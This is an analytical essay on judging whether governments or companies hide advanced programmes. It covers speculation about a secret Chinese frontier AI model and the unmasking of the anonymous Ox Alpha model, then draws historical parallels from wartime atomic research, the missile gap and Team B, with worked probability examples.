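At the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy for managing severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced models. Ma reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had also disclosed new restrictions. An academic quoted in the article called the changes "self-initiated". That may be right, but a state newspaper has reason to present them this way, and official pressure could also explain why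 several companies acted within weeks of a draft regulation.

If DeepSeek follows its policy closely, outsiders could learn a good deal from a decision to withhold its next model, as in the example with a ratio of 9. To use the decision as evidence, they would need to know which tests trigger a restriction and how often harmless models fail them.

### ChinaTalk's forecasts

The four ChinaTalk estimates of the chance of a secret Mythos-level model, made in July 2026, ranged from 10% to 45%. The analysts made them as part of a comparison of three possible outcomes: an open release with little interference, limited access that begins with ministries and important companies, and a "black box" that stays inside laboratories and government.

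| Analyst | Open release | Limited access | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

These forecasts are about how Beijing would react to a future model. An official who quoted Zhang's 45% as the chance that China already had a secret model comparable to Mythos would be misusing it.

The analysts relied on mostly the same evidence but drew on different precedents. Zhang emphasised China's nuclear and satellite programmes and the secret industrial cities of the Mao era. Aqib gave more weight to Moonshot's recent release of Kimi K3 without visible official scrutiny. Jordan thought Chinese leaders had learned from their crackdown on technology companies that the state could not produce the necessary breakthroughs alone, but he doubted that they would give away a powerful cyberweapon. Lily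 expected the private sector's success to make the Communist Party sceptical of a state takeover.

A government that received only the average, 22.5%, would not learn that the main disagreement is over whether Beijing will treat AI like a nuclear programme or like a consumer industry. Knowing this would be more useful than the average because it would help the government interpret new evidence. An order moving leading researchers into a closed institute would support Zhang's comparison, while another powerful open release would support Aqib's.

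Events since July favour the more open outcomes, at least for one important skill. Zhipu's open-weight model was comparable in September to an early version of Mythos at building exploits. M4 looks more like the limited-access outcome, although MiniMax admits that it trails the best foreign models. Neither case rules out a stronger secret model. Zhang said that if the black-box outcome happened, outsiders would not find out. An open release can prove her forecast wrong, but years without news could mean either that Beijing had hidden a model or that nobody had built one.

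### Ox Alpha, a usable model with an unknown maker

Unlike M4, which was announced but withheld, Ox Alpha became publicly available in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many developers. Anyone could run it for free, but the provider was anonymous and kept every prompt, according to *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026).

Guesses about Ox Alpha's origin changed daily. Сизов (2026) recounted in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* that people first suspected Zhipu, then an updated article suggested that it might be an unreleased Microsoft model. One Reddit post insisted that the model could not be Chinese, while another expressed "high confidence" that it was. Euronews' *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026) linked the release to growing fears that China would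 overtake the West.

Meanwhile, programmers collected better evidence. The newsletter TinyFish listed four clues: an error trace that pointed to Zhipu's servers, an error code that Zhipu also used, and two sets of trials in which the model matched the way GLM-5.3 divides text into tokens (30 of 30 in one set and 95 of 95 in the other). The two error messages both concern the servers and the two sets of matches both concern the model's vocabulary, so they are better treated as two strong clues than as the four independent ones TinyFish described. Another company would still have been unlikely to produce both.

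On 27 August Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). A government could have measured the model's abilities during the week or so when its developer was unknown, but doing so would have given the anonymous provider a copy of the test questions.

Zhipu had done something similar in February with a model called Pony Alpha. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* describes how users suspected DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic before the evidence pointed to Zhipu. Ox Alpha was the fifth anonymous model on OpenRouter in six months, and developers had eventually claimed all four earlier ones. But those developers wanted users and, eventually, credit. A ministry with a secret cyberweapon would have no reason to offer it on OpenRouter, so this record is no basis for estimating how often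 secret state models are discovered.

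## Atomic research in the Second World War: what missing papers revealed

Governments have since opened many files on wartime atomic research, so historians can check what people inferred at the time. A Soviet physicist noticed gaps in foreign journals and correctly concluded that the West was working on a bomb. In the same years, American and British leaders wrongly feared that Germany was ahead of them in building one.

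### Flyorov in the library

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and a colleague, working under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. After Germany invaded in June 1941, Flyorov joined the air force, which posted him near Voronezh. He went to the university library there to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, he found that everyone he knew to be working on fission had disappeared from the literature. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* recounts that he concluded foreign countries had classified the subject and were building an atomic bomb.

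Flyorov found that physicists who had been competing to publish on fission since early 1939 were missing from the journals. This was much harder to explain than the lack of citations to his own paper, which on its own would most likely have meant that nobody found the paper interesting.

In 1942 Flyorov sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When he got no answer, he wrote to Stalin. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, "the results will be so huge" that there would be no time to decide who was guilty of abandoning the Soviet work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Дьяков and Гуревич (2013) wrote in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of Flyorov's institute, that it was still unclear what had happened to the originals of his letters to the government.

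### How physicists stopped publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, began the campaign to keep fission research secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign from private papers and interviews. When Szilard first proposed secrecy in early 1939, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" But that spring Szilard and his friends persuaded Fermi's group at Columbia University to delay its papers, and leading British physicists agreed to support the plan.

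Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. The French doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees, and they feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published. They had also read a mistaken press release that made it seem the main result had already been published in America. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany responded by alerting their governments.

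The outbreak of war in September 1939 led to the secrecy that Szilard had failed to achieve. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld anything of possible military interest, but scientists in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded a few colleagues to withhold theirs. On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

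The US government took no part in the physicists' decision to stop publishing. Its uranium committee, set up in 1939, rarely met and did very little, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. A reader who noticed the missing papers that summer and inferred an American bomb programme would therefore have been wrong. The physicists had stopped publishing because they feared a German bomb. Flyorov's conclusion was correct by 1942 because Britain had since decided to build a bomb and the United States was moving towards the same decision.

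The ban did keep valuable information from Germany. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it for heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy hid the most useful results, but an attentive reader could still infer that something was being withheld.

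### What Moscow already knew

Soviet intelligence had much better evidence than Flyorov. In July 1941 a British government committee code-named MAUD reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway said in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that a copy reached Moscow that October through John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London. At first nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the material from Cairncross and his fellow spies was too good to be true. Cook wrote in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria suspected a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into costly and useless research.

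The missing papers could have helped to answer Beria's suspicion. A few British officers could forge a report, but faking the silence would have meant persuading dozens of ambitious physicists, many in another country, to give up credit for their discoveries. The silence also came from a different source than the report, so the two together made a stronger case than either alone. But Flyorov almost certainly did not know about the report, since even Kurchatov did not see it until October or November 1942.

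Some Russian accounts credit Flyorov's letters with restarting Soviet atomic research. The letters probably contributed, but the evidence does not single them out as the cause. The Soviet government had also received other intelligence, including information about German work. Soviet scientists had made earlier proposals too. In February 1941, Maslov (1941) urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying mostly on research published abroad. On 28 September 1942, Stalin signed a decree ordering research into whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes his decision to both pressure from his scientists and intelligence.

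The project stayed small. Its main laboratory started in 1943 with 11 scientists, including Flyorov, and Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

### Why the Allies feared a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, and controlled a uranium mine in Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt suggesting that Germany might already be working on a bomb, according to *Black holes were born* (2023). *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reprints a letter Einstein wrote the next year to Alexander Sachs, who had delivered the first one. In it, Einstein recalled telling the president that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German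 diplomat, was working with chemists studying uranium at a state research institute.

These facts pointed to a German uranium project, which did exist. According to the Nuclear Museum's history of the search for that project, American planners went much further and assumed, unless they knew otherwise, that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full capacity of German industry behind them.

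In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American plutonium research laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what his side knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He had reasoned from American progress and assumed that equally clever people would have made the same choices. His fear seems genuine, but it was also an argument for giving his own programme more money and staff.

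Another ground for concern, according to HistoryNet, was that the Germans quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied commandos and bombers had damaged it. This was good evidence that Germany wanted a reactor, but its determination to get heavy water was also partly a sign of a mistake. The Germans needed it so badly because they had wrongly rejected carbon.

The fear was reasonable in 1939 and 1940. German scientists had made the key discovery, and a government that waited for proof might not have had it until a bomb exploded. Wellerstein judged that the two countries were in similar positions until 1942. Compton's claim that Germany might be a year ahead was much weaker, though he did ask for more intelligence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, did not set up a dedicated group to collect it until late 1943. Until then, secrecy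 at home prevented the army from telling its own intelligence officers about atomic energy, so they could not analyse German progress.

### What Germany decided in 1942

While Compton was writing his memo, the German authorities were deciding not to prioritize a bomb. They knew one might be possible, but expected it to take an immense effort that Germany could not spare during the war. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had seen an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the whole German project.

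Some historians think Heisenberg understood how to make a bomb and hid this from Hitler's government, while others think he never worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. Holloway also described an intermediate possibility, that Heisenberg had too little enthusiasm for a bomb to do the work properly. The distinction would hardly have mattered to an intelligence officer in 1942, since the project would have been small in each case.

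The Germans also made an error. They thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed in building an atomic bomb, although German readers, too, could have noticed that American journals had stopped publishing atomic research. When Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, first heard about Hiroshima, he doubted that the bomb was atomic. Missing papers may reveal that a rival is trying to build something, but they won't alarm a reader who believes it can't be built.

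### British doubts and the Strasbourg papers

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress. The British had better networks in Germany than the Americans did, and an informant, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher there. They could account for Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were running a bomb project, and they found no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb would require.

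Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he called the British evidence "indirect and negative" and did not consider the question closed. He wanted an explanation for Germany's early interest in uranium and for repeated reports that it had enough raw material. Those reports may well have been right, since American forces later removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany assigned to the Soviet Union, and a Soviet team found another 100 tons. Germany had a large stock of the essential material but no bomb, just as a company can own thousands of chips without having trained a powerful model.

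Groves gave too little weight to the British failure to find a German bomb project, though he was right that their agents could have missed something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 50% chance of an industrial German bomb project and that the British would have missed one 20% of the time. Their failure to find it would lower the probability from 50% to 17%. By 1944 Groves also knew from his own enormous factories how hard such a project was to hide. Still, even a small chance of an atomic attack on London justified looking further.

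American and British teams of scientists and soldiers, known as the Alsos mission, therefore followed the advancing armies into Europe to seize documents, equipment and people. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit was their scientific leader. Clues led the mission to the university in Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists. Troops entered the city in November 1944. Weizsäcker, whom Einstein's letter had mentioned, was away, but he had left behind his papers, calculations and correspondence.

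Top-secret assessments then found that Germany had made "practically no progress" towards a bomb, according to The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023). Groves called the papers the most complete and dependable information his side had obtained. They were far better evidence than heavy-water purchases because they recorded what the scientists had achieved, and because Weizsäcker had not written his letters for Allied readers.

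The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as later calling the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence". At the time he was less sure and wanted confirmation. Groves was not entirely convinced until Allied forces had captured the remaining scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

### What happened once the first reason had gone

American leaders changed how they described the danger before they had proof. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he spoke of the race in the past tense to some of the same people. By the end of the year even the scientists building the bomb at Los Alamos seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left.

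The work continued because the government had another use for the bomb. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had already told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan, which had no atomic bomb. According to Wellerstein, the bomb gradually changed from a deterrent against Germany to a first-strike weapon. He added that the remaining doubt about Germany was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb was terrible enough to justify nearly anything.

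The mistaken fear helped to start the American programme, whose success led Stalin to begin a crash programme of his own. American intelligence then made the opposite error and underestimated the Soviet programme. Experts expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, almost four years after the Soviet Union tested one, as Houghton recounts in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence. In December 1945 Groves had claimed control of about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium supplies, but the next year Soviet prospectors found large deposits of uranium in their zone of Germany.

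### When silence is strong evidence

An analyst who wants to learn something from missing papers first needs to know how many there used to be. If papers appear independently at an average rate of λ a month, the probability of seeing none for *t* months by chance is:

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

A field that usually produces five papers a month has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing none for two months. A single laboratory that publishes four papers a year has a 51% chance, so a two-month gap in its papers would mean almost nothing.

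The analyst should also check whether the whole field stopped publishing at the same time. One physicist may fall ill, change subject or run out of ideas, but such reasons will not stop dozens of people in different cities in the same summer. That leaves causes they all share, such as a war, a shortage of paper or a new rule at the journals. The evidence is weaker if these ordinary causes explain the gap well.

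| Where papers on fission stopped | Ordinary explanation | What the physicists were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, from September 1939 | War, and a general ban on militarily useful papers | Modest research, mainly on reactors |
| Britain, from September 1939 | The same | Early research, then a decision in 1941 to build a bomb |
| United States, from mid-1940 | Little, since the country was neutral | Research with little government help, then a large bomb programme from 1942 |
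| Soviet Union, from June 1941 | Invasion | Mostly other war work until 1943 |

None of the four countries had a bomb programme under way when the papers stopped, so anyone who took the gaps as proof of one would have been wrong. The clearest example is the Soviet Union, where Kurchatov was protecting ships from magnetic mines and Flyorov was learning to service aircraft. An American reader who noticed that the two men had stopped publishing might have concluded that they were working on a bomb, as Flyorov concluded about the Americans.

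The American gap was the most informative because it opened while the country was at peace, but it became less informative as the war went on. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice. By then, general censorship could explain the missing fission papers. To test that explanation, Flyorov would have had to find out when the fission papers stopped and whether the same journals had kept publishing work in other branches of physics. One delayed release from an AI company gives analysts much less evidence, because the company has no steady rate of releases and many ordinary reasons to wait.

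A government can also avoid leaving a gap in the published research. Breit's committee held back only sensitive papers. If it had also encouraged well-known fission physicists to keep publishing minor results, Flyorov would have found their names in the library and might never have written to Stalin.

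## The missile gap and Team B: estimates made without direct observation

Soviet rockets surprised American intelligence in 1957, much as the Soviet atomic bomb had in 1949. In August Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) describes how missing such breakthroughs led the United States to seek better ways to collect intelligence. Meanwhile, its agencies forecast a large Soviet lead in ICBMs, which became known as the missile gap. In early 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, puts the true number of launchers at four.

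The agencies had made a similar mistake about bombers. At a Soviet air display in 1955, the same ten bombers apparently flew past repeatedly in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Observers counted at least 20 and, allowing for others under repair, estimated a fleet of up to 40.

### How a few test flights became 500 missiles

The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which the agencies wrote jointly and the director of the CIA submitted. The CIA's *SNIE 11-10-57* (December 1957) judged that Moscow gave the ICBM extremely high priority and might already be running a "crash" programme. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after its first ten, and 500 within two or three years. The agencies had chosen 500 as an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force.

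In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated in NIE 11-5-58, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, that the Soviet Union would probably have ten ICBMs in 1959 and had the capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They had detected between four and six long-range test flights. They admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of preparations to produce or deploy the missile, and a footnote explained that the figures of 100 and 500 measured only capacity, not what the Soviets would want or stockpile. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, summarised the estimate in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, writing that the Soviets "could have" 500 ICBMs in 1962. That was accurate, but a busy reader could easily take it for a forecast.

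Then the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. By June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact, though Khrushchev had good reason to say it whether or not it was true. The argument now ran as follows:

1. The tests proved that Soviet engineers could build an ICBM that worked.
2. Soviet factories could produce hundreds of them.
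3. Soviet leaders had reason to want hundreds and said that production had begun.
4. The Soviet Union would therefore soon have hundreds.

The first two steps were correct, and the third was at least plausible. The fourth doesn't follow, because capacity sets only an upper limit on what a country builds, just as a chip count sets only an upper limit on the compute in a training run. Actual production also depended on what the Soviet leaders had decided, which the agencies did not know.

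The first Soviet ICBM, which Western analysts called the SS-6, flew well but was impractical as a weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities, and burned a very cold fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller successor. The SS-6 tests continued, and the rocket went on to carry most of the Soviet space programme. American analysts took the continued testing as their strongest evidence of a coming deployment. Parkinson and Potter call this the major flaw in the estimates.

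### Four agencies, one set of evidence

Some of the evidence already pointed to a smaller programme. In August 1959 a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the Soviet missile tests. At its previous meeting the panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July, but the Soviets had carried out only 15. The slow testing changed the panel's description of the programme much more than its forecast. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, yet it still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

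In February 1960 the agencies approved NIE 11-8-59, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which took the same view. According to Parkinson and Potter, the agencies based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on two. They also tried to work out what Soviet planners would need, and calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases. They judged that this would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate* of November 1959 had explained that the agencies relied on supposed Soviet requirements because of a "paucity of positive intelligence".

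The Air Force believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be content with deterring an attack. It forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. The Army and Navy preferred the low end of the range. By August 1960 the agencies could not agree even on a range, so they described three possible programmes and recorded who supported each. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the mid-1961 figures for that estimate.

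| Estimate | Whose view | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | Main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
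| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | Main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | | 4 | 91 |

The Army and Navy came closest, partly because the Army took the lack of sightings seriously. In a dissent to NIE 11-8-60, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that his colleagues overestimated the threat by dismissing this evidence as insufficient. He was right, though the Army's own figure for mid-1961 was still more than ten times too high. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. A high estimate of Soviet forces helped the Air Force argue for more bombers and missiles, so the services competing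 with it for money benefited from a lower one.

### What the U-2 could not settle

The CIA's U-2 spy planes took detailed photographs but had not covered large areas of the Soviet Union. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed only the known test range at Tyuratam. Of the others, it rated none "probable" and four "possible", left twelve undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or negative. The Air Force replied that American intelligence collection was missing the evidence. According to Military Wiki, General Curtis LeMay argued that the missiles were in the places the U-2 had not photographed.

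Even patchy coverage can reveal a good deal about a large programme. The agencies later used eight launchers per complex in their projections, and at that ratio 160 launchers would have meant 20 complexes. If the flights had covered only a fifth of the likely territory, they would have had an 80% chance of missing a single complex, but only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of missing all 20. The U-2 therefore could not rule out a few missiles, but its failure to find any sites was strong evidence against hundreds.

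This calculation assumes that the flights covered a fair sample of the places where the Soviets might build. If the Soviets had deliberately put every complex beyond the planes' reach, the flights would have found none, however many existed. LeMay could therefore have been right, but only if the Soviets had hidden the whole programme, and the agencies had other reasons to doubt that.

Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile analysis, used American experience to estimate that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. He and his colleague Edward Proctor could explain the missing launch sites by the limits of the U-2, but they could not explain why they saw none of the other signs that such a large effort should have left. American experience was an uncertain guide, however, because the two countries might deploy missiles differently,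 as the CIA (1961) acknowledged in an annex to a later estimate.

The agencies hoped to settle the matter with a flight over Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected launch areas, on 1 May 1960. Soviet forces shot down the plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and the United States stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union. The estimate with three incompatible programmes followed in August.

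### Corona and the estimate of September 1961

That same month Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. They were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk, and pictures from June and July 1961 showed two more complexes.

Two other kinds of evidence helped explain what the satellites found. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam. Moscow said only that the commander of its rocket forces had died in an air crash, but CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the test range and gradually worked out what had happened. Further tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a second-generation ICBM, which gave them a reason not to build many first-generation missiles. Then Oleg Penkovsky,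 a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said that Khrushchev's large ICBM force was a hoax and practically non-existent. Penkovsky's word alone was not enough to overturn the estimate, but it agreed with evidence the CIA had obtained independently.

In September 1961, Gen. Cabell sent the White House a CIA assessment that June's figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). On 21 September, the agencies issued NIE 11-8/1-61. In this estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (CIA, 1961), they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely, and they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. They had not previously suspected two of these, and many places they had suspected turned out to be empty.

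The agencies could now base their forecasts on building sites instead of factory capacity. For the low end of their mid-1963 range, they added eight complexes of eight launchers each to ten existing launchers, for a total of 74. For the high end, they added twelve complexes to 25 launchers, for a total of 121. They rounded these totals to 75 and 125. The actual number was 91. They declined to give a figure beyond mid-1963 because they had not yet reviewed how the new evidence affected the longer term.

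The new evidence also confirmed that the Soviet Union had deployed a large force of medium-range missiles. The agencies estimated 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe, essentially the same as their June estimate. The missiles Moscow had built in large numbers therefore could not reach America. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 ICBM launchers because it thought the first missile had performed too well for the Soviets to have deployed so few.

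### How the gap affected American politics

Senator John F. Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958, the earliest recorded use according to Military Wiki. The next year the columnist Joseph Alsop cited "classified intelligence" that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, when the United States would have 130. Kennedy made the gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. An NSA employee later recalled that newspapers at the time reported that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers.

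President Eisenhower's officials struggled to explain why their estimates of Soviet missiles were falling. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now judged what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by asking the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, why the "yardstick" had changed. Johnson had reason to be suspicious, since a government can change its method to get rid of an embarrassing number. But the agencies were right to judge Soviet intentions, even though their estimates were still far too high.

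The effect on American missile building is harder to isolate, because the gap added to the pressure for a build-up but cannot fully explain it. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* records that both Eisenhower and Kennedy struggled to make policy in response to the supposed Soviet advantage. According to Gresham, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to match the new American force to the Soviet one and had to rely on inflated estimates, while the Air Force's bomber command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara settled on 1,000 ICBMs, about eleven times the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1963. But Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, attributes that figure to a different calculation, the number of weapons the United States needed to destroy a set share of Soviet people and industry after absorbing a surprise attack.

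### Team B and the submarines

In the following years the Soviet Union built hundreds of ICBMs, and critics now accused the estimators of underestimating Soviet forces. Senator Malcolm Wallop, in a statement attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), complained that the agencies had first judged that Moscow would not try to match the American force, then that it would not build a much larger one, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. In 1976 a board of presidential advisers persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let three outside panels reexamine the secret evidence. Two panels studied technical questions. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, studied Soviet aims and is the one people usually mean by Team B.

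The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), stated that the panel's members had been chosen for their "more somber view" of the threat. They had at most twelve weeks to do their work. They accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win such a war.

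Part of their case concerned American missile submarines, which could retaliate after an attack because the Soviets could not find them. Navies usually hunt submarines by sound. A non-acoustic system would look for other traces, such as a disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field or a wake near the surface. The agencies had concluded in 1975 that the Soviets had "little potential" to detect and track these submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B argued against this in stages:

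1. Neutralising the submarines was one of Moscow's highest priorities.
2. The Soviets knew that their acoustic technology was behind, so in the mid-1960s they made a major commitment to non-acoustic research.
3. Their spending had grown for ten years, yet nobody had seen a finished system, which was "difficult to understand".
4. They might therefore already have deployed one that the Americans had not recognised.
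5. It was "illogical" to forecast ten years without success.

Some of Team B's criticism is sound. The United States had done little non-acoustic research of its own, so its analysts might not have recognised a Soviet success. Failing to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there if the search would probably have missed it. Ten years is also a long time to forecast in a field where the agencies admitted to large gaps in their knowledge. Team B was less fair when it said the agencies had implied a zero probability of success, because "little potential" is not zero.

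Its example of a technical breakthrough also proved little. American researchers had doubled the range of an airborne magnetic detector to a mile or more. An aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour and detecting submarines a mile to either side would search 400 square miles an hour and would need 2,500 hours to cover a million square miles of ocean. Such a detector would be far more useful for pinpointing a submarine whose rough position was known than for finding one in the open ocean.

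The argument goes wrong at the fourth stage, where the lack of a visible system becomes a reason to suspect a hidden one. Heavy spending without results is also what a failing research programme looks like. And if seeing a system would make its existence more probable, not seeing one must make it less probable, or at best leave it unchanged. For a claim *H* and an observation *E*, this follows from:

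$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)$$

The probability before looking is an average of the two possible probabilities after looking, weighted by how likely each result is, so they can't both be higher than the original probability. In the following example, with made-up figures, there is a 20% chance that the Soviets have deployed a system, and American intelligence would notice a deployed system 40% of the time.

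| Possibility | Before looking | After seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No deployed system | 80% | 87% |
| A system the Americans would notice | 8% | 0% |
| A system the Americans would miss | 12% | 13% |

In the table, the lack of sightings lowers the chance that the Soviets have deployed any system at all from 20% to 13%. If American intelligence would notice a system only 5% of the time, that chance falls only to 19%. The chance of a hidden system rises slightly because one of the alternatives has been ruled out, which helps to explain why the argument is tempting. Team B could reasonably have said that the lack of sightings hardly mattered, but not that it pointed to a secret deployment.

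Team B's claim about a hidden Soviet submarine detector becomes unfalsifiable if a sighting would confirm it and the absence of one is taken to suggest concealment. The declassified text of the submarine section does not identify any observation that would have counted against such a system. Team B could have proposed some, such as Soviet ships repeatedly failing to react to American submarines nearby. It did ask for a thorough review of the evidence by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", which would have been a better way to settle the question than reasoning from Soviet priorities. The Air Force's earlier claim about missiles was easier to test. An ICBM complex is large and stays in one place, so there were fewer places to hide one as satellites photographed more territory, whereas a submarine detector might be small enough to fit inside an aircraft.

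Team B also repeated the weak inference of the missile gap estimates when it assessed the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. It noted that the Backfire could reach the United States by refuelling in flight, and that a larger factory might raise production above the 500 or so aircraft Team B already expected by early 1984. But it conceded that the Soviets had no sizeable tanker fleet, had practised little refuelling and flew relatively short missions, which suggested that they intended the bomber for targets nearer the Soviet Union.

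### The dispute over the exercise

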